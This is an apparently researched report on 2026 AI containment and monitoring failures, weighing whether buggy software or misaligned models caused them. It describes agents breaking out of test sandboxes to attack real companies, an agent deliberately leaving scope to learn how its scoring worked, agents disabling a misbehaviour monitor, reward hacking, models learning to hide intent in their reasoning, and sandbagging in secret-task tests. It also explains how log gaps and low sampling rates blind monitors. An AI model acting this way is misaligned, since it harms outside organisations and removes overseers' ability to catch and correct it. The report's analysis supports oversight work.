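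Meta confirmed a similar case in August. According to a statement reported in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Irregular's misconfiguration gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed that organisation's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Meta has not confirmed this. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*.

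Irregular says that its customers' later disclosures all concern the issue that Anthropic had already made public. The Meta case is therefore evidence that another company's model would attack a real target, but not that a second test environment had failed. A letter to Meta from US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) blurs this difference by referring to models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access across several sandboxes. That describes OpenAI's agents well, but agents in Irregular's environment were given internet access without any effort.

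### Was the infrastructure or the model to blame?

Some commentators see these incidents as ordinary security failures. Others blame misaligned models, which pursue goals or use methods that their developers would reject.

In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorts the year's headlines about escaped AI into four stories and finds that in three of them, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the weak point was in the kind of infrastructure that technology offices already manage. VentureBeat's *The credential that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face* accepts that the escape from OpenAI was exotic but regards the rest as ordinary credential theft. Irregular argues that its incident reveals nothing notable about any model's behaviour, because the real company's security was so poor that most leading models could easily break in. That shows only that the models could attack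 the company, not whether they should have, and Irregular itself says that they stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

The infrastructure explanation fits Irregular's tests better than OpenAI's. An intruder inside Irregular's environment would have found an open connection. At OpenAI, an intruder would have needed access to the research network and the skill to find flaws in the package server unknown to its maker. OpenAI had supplied both by running highly capable agents there. But it had also connected the server to the internet, which is a routine design choice and a poor one for a test of hacking ability.

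#### What the agents knew

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, which tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities, disagrees. In *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), he says OpenAI's models understood that the company did not want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway".

The independent inquiry by Wijk and colleagues supports him on this point. It found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas the inquiry found that they had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check,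 so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The inquiry's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The inquiry did not cover the training incidents in May, so it cannot establish how the models acquired these habits.

#### Anthropic's change of mind

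In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and its chain of thought repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both operational security and alignment problems. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

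Anthropic had changed its mind partly because of an experiment in which it restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

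According to the same report, the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is compatible with the finding of misalignment, because both the connection and the model's conduct were necessary. Looking at cases in which only one of them was present is therefore more useful than asking which was "the" cause.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test. According to Anthropic, the model still took a series of unauthorised actions online, which a misconfigured network cannot explain. Google's models broke into three real companies' systems but ended each intrusion once they determined that the company was real, according to Google's account in Willison (2026). They still went too far, but they did much less with access to real targets than OpenAI's agents did. The damage therefore depends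 heavily on the model's behaviour, as well as on what a weak boundary lets it reach.

#### How bad environments produce bad behaviour

OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, but calls the incident an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. This is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline. All three had occurred together in May, in ordinary training runs, and more than a fifth of the tasks in the July test had never been solved.

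OpenAI's timeline also suggests that the two explanations are more connected than the dispute implies. Impossible tasks and a poorly guarded server gave the model opportunities to practise getting around restrictions, and training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it misbehaved more than any other Anthropic model given the same tests. Faulty software can therefore contribute to an incident by training a model to look for gaps, and later by leaving one open.

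The software around a model can also improve its behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran its agents with the harness and standing instructions that customers use. Without any retraining, the agents became less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside systems.

Even so, a laboratory cannot rely on its agents' good behaviour alone, because it runs so many tests. Anthropic's first review found attacks in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If better instructions or training made attacks a hundred times rarer, a company that repeated the same number of tests would still have about a 6% chance of at least one attack on a real organisation, assuming the runs were independent. They are not fully independent, since four of the six runs with attacks were attempts at the same test. A sandbox that was really offline would have stopped all six attacks.

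A sandbox is harder to keep offline when the agent inside looks for ways out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI removed the package server from its research containers in July. Zinner's *What Would It Take to Restart?* (2026) describes how, on September 20, another OpenAI agent in a training sandbox that was supposed to be offline found that it could still reach the service that looks up website addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

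## Which bugs silently weaken monitoring, logging and training safeguards?

A monitor that has stopped receiving data raises no alerts, just as it would if every agent were behaving well, so developers can go on trusting it for months. Containment failures are often easier to notice because they change something outside the sandbox. When agents overloaded OpenAI's package server in July 2026, for example, the server stopped working and people had to investigate. Staff can also let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's did in June 2026, but then they at least know that something has happened.

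### What a gap in the logs does to a monitor

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose agents take 1,000 bad actions in a month, and a monitor recognises 90% of the bad actions it reads. A bug then drops a fifth of the logs before they reach the monitor. It reads 800 of the bad actions and catches 720 of them, so its real detection rate is

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or 72%.

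Missed actions have nearly tripled, from 100 to 280, but the monitor's results don't show this. Alerts have fallen from 900 to 720, which looks like an improvement in the agents' behaviour. The monitor still scores 90% if the developers test it on stored examples, because those examples don't pass through the broken part.

The calculation assumes that the bug drops logs at random. If the missing fifth comes from one kind of agent, and that kind takes all the bad actions, the monitor catches none of them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) warns that more capable models might learn which traffic goes unmonitored and exploit it.

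Developers do measure how much of the bad behavior a monitor sees it actually catches. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on a set of known reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. That part caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. The monitor's overall catch rate also depends on the share of real activity that reaches it, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

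Monitors can be set to read only a tiny share of an AI system's actions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, says that one monitor reads a quarter of the consequential tool calls made by Anthropic's common internal coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. Even a perfect monitor would miss 499 out of 500 isolated bad actions in that second category, though an attack that takes many calls is more likely to appear in the sample. The blogger adds that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This may help explain why Anthropic found its models' attacks on real companies only by searching old records. The gap is a boundary error, not a software defect, because Anthropic chose these sampling rates.

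In another incident in the report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out about the agents because the jobs had disappeared.

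Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. Without the missing log, however, it cannot tell whether the model misunderstood its task or knowingly went beyond it. The lack of a log also delayed the discovery. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

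Agents can also create gaps in monitoring themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had disabled parts of an internal system for monitoring misbehaviour, according to Rao (2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). This was model behaviour that OpenAI did not want, but a boundary error made it possible by leaving the monitor within the agents' reach.

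### A setting that turned off a filter and its log

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractors who talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic writes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one.

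The cause was a flag (a setting attached to the traffic) that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing from the contractors' traffic. If it had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would have seen dangerous requests going through and could have asked why. The flag seems to have worked as designed but on the wrong people's conversations, which makes this a boundary error.

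Anthropic could look for damage afterwards only because it had kept the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the humans had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of model defences. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have served both harmful and legitimate purposes.

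This is fairly reassuring, but it relies on one model's ability to spot the right transcripts among a very large number. Anthropic was less reassured about its safeguards in general, writing that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, rated the risk as "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms. Anthropic now says the rating should have been "low".

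### Files missing from Copilot's audit log

Companies keep audit logs to find out who read which files, for example after an employee leaves for a competitor. Microsoft tells customers that once they enable auditing, the system logs Copilot use automatically.

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording it. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that the record was missing when Copilot's answer did not include a link to the file. A user could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance. Korman found the problem by accident while testing a product that depended on the log.

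Korman describes the log as empty in such cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower flaw, in which audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document-sharing service, were missing some of their contents. Either way, an investigator could not have learned from the log that Copilot had opened the file. Copilot seems to have recorded the files it cited instead of the files it read, which are usually but not always the same. This is a software defect because the log was meant to record access. Leaving out a link at a user's request was not a model error.

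Microsoft told Korman on August 2 that it would release a full fix on August 17, six weeks after his report. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the flaw a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but gave it no CVE identifier. The company said that it issues identifiers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that it would update Copilot for them. On August 14 it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman objects that companies use audit logs in investigations and lawsuits, and that some need them to comply with medical privacy laws.

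Korman is right about this. Microsoft's rule makes sense for a flaw that an attacker might use in the future, because an automatic update removes the danger, but the update did not complete the older logs. A customer who later consults a log from early 2025 needs to know that a file missing from it may still have been read, and only Microsoft could tell every customer. The decision also means that researchers who study such flaws by counting CVEs will miss this one.

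### Why developers keep reasoning away from the reward

A model's chain of thought can also serve as a kind of log, and in March 2025 OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* tested how useful it is. GPT-4o checked a more advanced model's work on programming tasks for reward hacks. It detected them much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it could see only the actions and outputs.

The usefulness of this log depends on how developers train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks. Each attempt, called an episode, contains the model's reasoning, actions and answer. Reward code scores the episode, sometimes using another model, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that came before high scores.

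Suppose a model's reasoning describes a plan to make a failing test pass by deleting it, and the model then does so. If the reward code reads only the result, it might wrongly give a high score, but a monitor can still find the plan in the reasoning. If the code also reads the reasoning, it may give a low score because of the stated plan. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model either to stop cheating or to keep cheating without writing about it. According to the blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI's paper showed that current models under enough pressure learn to hide their intent and still cheat a great deal.

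Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward calculation. If they fail, the model still runs without crashing or scoring badly, but its reasoning may contain fewer alarming statements, as it would after a successful safety effort.

### Anthropic's exposure errors

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its published description of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it had persisted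 through the training of at least three models.

A separate, earlier error had also exposed reasoning during the training of Opus 4.6. According to Redwood Research, it affected less than 0.01% of samples. These were concentrated near the end of training, where they might have had a disproportionate influence on the finished model. Both errors are software defects, because the code gave the reward calculation reasoning that Anthropic had meant to withhold.

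Claude Opus 4's reasoning also reached the process that judged its behaviour, but Redwood attributes this to a miscommunication. Anthropic apparently had not clearly decided at the time whether to avoid training against the chain of thought. This exposure fits "boundary error" better than "software defect", because there was no settled requirement for the code to break. Better tests of the code would not have prevented it, because the engineers first had to know what to test for.

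In its August 2026 report, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic says it previously believed it had removed almost all sources of exposure, "only to discover additional sources" in further analysis. The report gives new estimates for a longer list of models. The right-hand column below adds the calculated probability of finding at least one exposed episode in a random sample of 100.

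| Model | Exposed episodes | Chance of at least one in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | over 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

Thezvi calls the new figures worse than expected. That is true of the number of models, but the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% to 5.1%. The August figures count exposed episodes "that were trained on", so Anthropic may have left out episodes it generated and then discarded. The figures are also lower bounds.

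#### Did the exposure do any harm?

In one of several relevant tests in Anthropic's April report, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. This test cannot detect a thought the model never wrote down.

In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. When they wrote long chains of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded undetected, while Mythos Preview did about 3.8% of the time. In a third test, another agent tried to extract a password that the model was told to keep secret. All recent models revealed it in long conversations, and Mythos Preview was somewhat worse at protecting it than Opus 4.6.

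Anthropic concluded in April that the error may plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but that this ability was still low. It acknowledged that the secret was in the prompt, which may have made it unusually hard for the model to avoid mentioning. The researchers also had not trained the model specifically for these tasks, and could not rule out that it was deliberately performing badly.

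These tests also can't isolate the effect of the error, because they compare Mythos Preview with older models that differ from it in many ways, and Opus 4.6 had been exposed too. Anthropic would have needed to train a second Mythos Preview without the error. Even so, according to thezvi, the company had come to believe by August that the exposure substantially reduced how well people can monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning. It had found no sign that the reasoning had become a less faithful account of how the model reaches its answers.

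A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the Alignment Forum version of Redwood's article, doubted that any training against the reasoning had taken place, because code that checks whether a model has completed an office task has no need to examine the model's reasoning. Another commenter replied that a model acting as judge might well penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic says that the exposed reasoning sometimes reached preference models, which score responses by how good they seem overall. This supports the second commenter, at least for part of the training.

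#### Redwood's criticism of the process

Redwood argues that the errors show inadequate processes, and that Anthropic should have changed how it worked after the first technical error in Opus 4.6. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that somebody could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

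Redwood wrote this before the August estimates, which weaken part of the argument. If only 0.2% of episodes were exposed in Opus 4.6, 100 random samples would most likely have contained none. The criticism holds for Mythos Preview, where the same check would almost certainly have found several. The main difficulty was probably that someone had to decide to look, with no sign of a problem in the model's scores.

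The article also credits Anthropic for reporting the errors, and notes that protecting the chain of thought had not been a top priority because the company's safety case did not depend much on it. Redwood expects Anthropic to be more careful with the central parts of its safety plan. The biological classifiers were a central part, so the eleven months without them suggest that this expectation was too generous.

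In its August report, Anthropic answers some of the criticism by admitting that its earlier confidence was mistaken. The company has introduced controls meant to bring exposure below 0.1%, according to a Benzinga article on Webull. Reading a hundred samples could not confirm that, because at a rate of 0.1% they would contain an exposed episode only about one time in ten.

#### A training bug that people noticed

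Another bug in the same report shows why some training errors are noticed quickly. Anthropic had built a set of examples in which a model has already misbehaved and then admits it. The model was supposed to learn only from the admission, but the bug gave equal weight to all the text attributed to the model, so the training also taught it to misbehave.

At that stage, the model did worse on tests of harmlessness and flattery, and was roughly twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue harmful behaviour that someone else had started in its name. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the faulty data, and the result became Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This bug made the model look worse on tests that Anthropic was already running, whereas an exposed chain of thought can make a model look better.

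Leaked test questions can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has practised on a safety test may pass it without being any safer elsewhere. Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report and published the model's criticisms. One of them, according to The Next Web, was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

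### OpenAI's graders

Redwood's article had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake while training several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Outsiders had taken the lack of a reported problem as evidence that there was none, and OpenAI had not known about the mistake either.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses evidence that OpenAI shared before publication. OpenAI had accidentally included the chain of thought in what it gave some graders, which are language models that read a record of an episode and help determine its reward. It discovered the errors when it built an automatic detector and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, but it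 is unclear how much of the model's training this percentage covers.

OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little damage. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found that they agreed about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions. It also tracked a "monitorability score", a measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, which stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected. Anthropic's tests lacked this kind of comparison, and OpenAI did not make it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received, yet did not change certain properties of the reasoning.

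Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure had caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Two blind graders might disagree 3% of the time just because of their instructions, so the comparison could miss an effect in 1% of episodes. The reviewer imagines that a model mentions a hidden desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and that the grader marks it down only there. The share of all episodes in which this happens would be

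0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 in a million.

The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore the monitorability score, stayed the same.

The review gives the result of this multiplication as 150 in a million, which is ten times too high. The reviewer then argues that OpenAI's training runs are so large that even this small fraction might be more training than most published experiments on the subject used. That is less likely with the corrected figure, but it can't be ruled out because OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed such statements, or others equally concerning, at about 3%. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but developers would have lost an early sign that the model had goals they did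 not want.

OpenAI told Redwood that it considered the imagined case unlikely but could not share its reasons. It edited its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but the reviewer still thinks the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence. Most such disclosures seem to have this limit, because the company that made the error also holds the training records needed to measure its effects.

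OpenAI's detector may prevent the mistake from recurring, but it cannot restore reasoning that a model has already learned to leave out. Both companies also train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, so a later model could learn to make the same omissions even if its own reward code is never given its chain of thought.

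## How often is the software at fault rather than the model?

Bugs in ordinary code have defeated safety measures, but nobody has published a study that reliably measures how often this happens. Such a study would need a representative sample of failures and a reliable way to establish the cause of each. Depending on the count, software is at fault in all cases, about half, or none, and much of this variation comes from how people collected the cases.

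### Flaws that need a language model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, looked for flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a language model is involved. They searched three public databases for known flaws in all 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and had 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then reconstructed the attacks, from the input an attacker controls to the operation that does the damage. They kept 116 flaws as related to language models and found that 41 of these needed a model. They left doubtful cases out of the 41, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

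Some software flaws can be exploited only through a model's output, while others don't depend on it. vLLM, a program for running models, had a bug in the code that reads a model's tool requests (CVE-2025-9141). To exploit it, an attacker had to get a model to write a harmful request. The Transformers library had a bug that let a specially made model file run code on the computer of anyone who loaded it, before the model had written anything (CVE-2024-11394).

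The 41 flaws are 35% of the 116 and 1.4% of the 2,888, which is the total number of recorded flaws in the listed components. Those components include general computing frameworks as well as AI tools, so the 1.4% would fall if Huntr added another general framework with hundreds of known flaws, even if nothing about agents changed.

The higher figure depends on which flaws the reviewers considered related to language models. The paper's definition covers any flaw in a system that includes a model, so other reviewers might have kept many more than 116. If they had kept twice as many and still found 41 that needed a model, the share would be 18%.

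Ma and colleagues also checked an earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, and found that only 11 of its 1,229 flaws (0.9%) needed a model. The dataset goes back to 2008, long before developers connected large language models to other software, so its older entries could not have needed one.

#### Types and severity

Twenty of the 41 flaws involved running code or expressions that a model had written, as LangChain's arithmetic component did. Another seven involved database queries that a model had written, and seven more let a model choose a powerful tool or specify what the tool should do. The remaining seven were in code that displayed or parsed a model's output.

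Of the 41 flaws that need a model, 21 (51.2%) were critical. The paper's abstract and body both report that this share is higher than for other flaws, but they differ on how much. The abstract puts it 15.5% above the share for AI-system flaws that do not need a model and 30.3% above the share for conventional flaws. The body gives 28.8%, nearly twice the abstract's figure, and 35.1%. If these are percentage points, about 36% of the flaws in the first comparison group were critical according to the abstract, and about 22% according to the body.

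The severity probably depends more on what the code did with the model's output than on the model, since remote code execution gets a high score whether a person or a model wrote the text. The sample is also small, so even if the 41 were a random sample of such flaws, the true share rated critical could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 66%.

### What vulnerability databases leave out

Vulnerability databases contain only software flaws, so they can't show how often software is at fault rather than the model. If a model misunderstands its task and deletes the wrong folder, using permissions that its user meant it to have, there is no software flaw to record. The databases also miss some software flaws, such as the gaps in Copilot's audit log, for which Microsoft issued no identifier.

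Most entries are not in safety measures either. Ma and colleagues give the example of Open WebUI, an interface for chatting with models, which had a flaw in how it handled file paths (CVE-2024-7034) that an attacker could exploit through ordinary requests. Such a flaw matters to safety if the same machine also runs a monitor or a policy engine, because both depend on the machine being secure. But Open WebUI is not designed to restrain a model, and Ma and colleagues did not sort their 2,888 flaws by whether they were in code that is.

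The software was at fault even in the 41 flaws that need a model. In each case, some code trusted a model's output when it should not have, although the paper's abstract describes the threats as "caused by LLMs". To check whether a repair worked, the researchers gave the repaired code a fixed set of malicious outputs and tested whether it blocked them. A repair could therefore remove the flaw even if the model kept producing those outputs. The 1.4% measures how often a model has a part in the attack, so it is weak evidence of how often models or software cause failures.

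### Counts that start from the model's behaviour

OpenAI publishes a list selected in the opposite way. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced it in September 2026 with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". By October 16 the list had grown to 19 cases, all examples of misalignment, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. A model is at fault in every case on both lists because the compilers were looking for such cases. A bug that disabled a monitor while the model behaved well would not qualify for either list.

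The software around the model still contributed to some of OpenAI's cases. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another model graded the answers and did not consistently penalise this. Forlini reports that it marked some of the answers as correct. Training may therefore have reinforced the behaviour.

The four cases OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. It has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning and evaluations, which implies that the monitoring had gaps before. Some of the same incidents could also count as monitoring failures.

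### Counts that include both

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, because its researchers looked for several kinds of cause in each case. They analysed 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or of weaknesses that could have let them do so. The model was a cause in 168 reports (58%), the harness in 218 (75%), and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105 (36%).

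At least 168 + 218 − 290 = 96 reports, a third of the total, involve both the model and the harness. In a typical example, a model tries to delete something it should keep, the harness blocks its built-in deletion tool, and the model uses a shell command instead.

Not every cause in the harness is a bug. The table below matches the researchers' categories to the four labels used here for causes. The matches are judgement calls, and one report can appear in several rows.

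| Cause found by Zhong and colleagues | Reports | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| The model took an action the user did not want | 130 | Model behaviour |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 | Model behaviour, except where the model no longer had the instructions |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | Model behaviour |
| A policy, command filter or sandbox did not give adequate protection | 147 | Mostly boundary error |
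| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 | Boundary error |
| The user had approved all actions in advance | 80 | Human decision |
| The approval prompt did not show what would happen | 31 | Boundary error |

On this reading, most of the harness's failures were boundary errors. For example, the command filters were designed to evaluate a command by its text, so fixing their coding mistakes would not have solved the problem.

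Some of the labels also blame one part for a problem that belongs more to another. In 28 reports, the user's instructions had dropped out of the model's context when a long session was shortened. The researchers count these against the model, though they note that a better model alone could not solve the problem. It would make more sense to blame the software that manages the context, which would reduce the model's total by up to 28. Similarly, at least 25 of the 105 reports involving the user's review concern only an uninformative prompt, which is more the software's fault than the user's.

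The sample could overstate the harness's share for two reasons. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where people often report problems to a product's developers and so have a reason to describe what the product did wrong. Also, 83 of the reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm, and some of these presumably involve a gap in the harness and no error by a model. Only 11 reports came from the US government's vulnerability database, so a researcher who relied on that source alone would have missed nearly all of the sample.

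#### Why another study found almost no mixed causes

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examined 1,196 failures described on GitHub and reached a very different result. It attributed 51.7% to the agent, 47.5% to something outside the agent, and only 0.8% to a mixture. Most of the failures were ordinary breakdowns, such as an outside service that stopped responding, and few had much to do with safety.

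The researchers explain their categories with a failed tool call. If the agent makes up a wrong argument for the tool, they attribute the failure to the agent. If the request is valid but the outside service is unavailable, they attribute it to the service. If the service returns a malformed response and the agent doesn't check it, both may be at fault. All three failures look like the same error to the user.

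The two studies differ so much on mixed causes partly because they count differently. Li and colleagues first used a language model to split each GitHub discussion into steps that contain a single fault, and then gave each failure one main source. If a model made a mistake and a faulty tool let it through, this method could record two separate failures, each with its own cause. Zhong and colleagues would record one report with two causes. The 0.8% therefore doesn't measure how often a bug and a misbehaving model combine.

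"Agent" is also a broader category than "model". Li and colleagues found visible repairs for seven failures they had blamed on the agent, and developers had fixed three of these by changing the configuration, the framework or the documentation. The labels are fairly reliable but not exact, since agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when a second person independently labelled the sources of 150 failures. The researchers warn that their percentages don't measure how common such failures are in practice.

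#### Bugs in agent frameworks

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 bugs that developers had fixed in five agent frameworks. It distinguishes defects in the framework, mistakes by developers who use it, and failures in which the code works as intended but the agent does not achieve its goal. The study counts only the framework defects, so it does not show how common the other two are and cannot be used to compare the number of tool bugs with the number of model errors.

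In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,669 bug reports, some of which described incorrect use of a framework or unsuitable settings. They attributed 25.6% of the reports to problems with programming interfaces, where pieces of software call one another. They left out warnings about security problems that nobody had observed in a running program, which may have excluded some of the flaws that matter most for safety.

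Both studies show how easily people could mistake a software bug for a model's error. In 76% of the reports that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the main symptom was that the framework did the wrong thing rather than, say, crashing. Zhang and colleagues identified symptoms that include ignoring a user's settings and keeping an incomplete record of what an agent did. A user who told an agent not to do something and then saw it happen might well blame the model.

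### Grok's offensive posts

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted extremist messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software bug, although the posts looked like the work of a model with terrible values. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation. Late on July 7, xAI updated code that prepares material for Grok, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions that the company had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours.

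xAI ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find out which ones mattered. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it traced the posts to a few lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

On this account, the update was a software defect, because the code added text that xAI had meant to retire. But in a statement quoted by Wccftech, the company went further and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That is true only in that the update did not change the model. As described, the experiments tested different instructions, so they could show which instructions mattered but not whether another model would have behaved better. None of the lines quoted above is an instruction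 to praise extremists. A model with firmer limits might have answered the same posts bluntly and informally without endorsing them.

Musk had given a different explanation on July 9, writing that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with the company's account, because the bug supplied bad instructions and a compliant model followed them.

A few days later, xAI described two problems with its new model, Grok 4, that did not involve faulty code. When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and could pick up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes looked up Musk's. According to the company's statement, included in a later post by Willison (2025), both problems came from the model's own searches and reasoning, but xAI responded by changing the model's prompts. How a company fixes a problem is therefore poor evidence of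 what caused it.

### A test for attribution

To separate the two causes, an investigator has to change one part of the system while keeping the other fixed, and then do the reverse. This gives two questions:

- Would the safety measure have held if the code had been correct and the model had produced the same output?
- Would it have held if the code had been the same and the model had behaved well?

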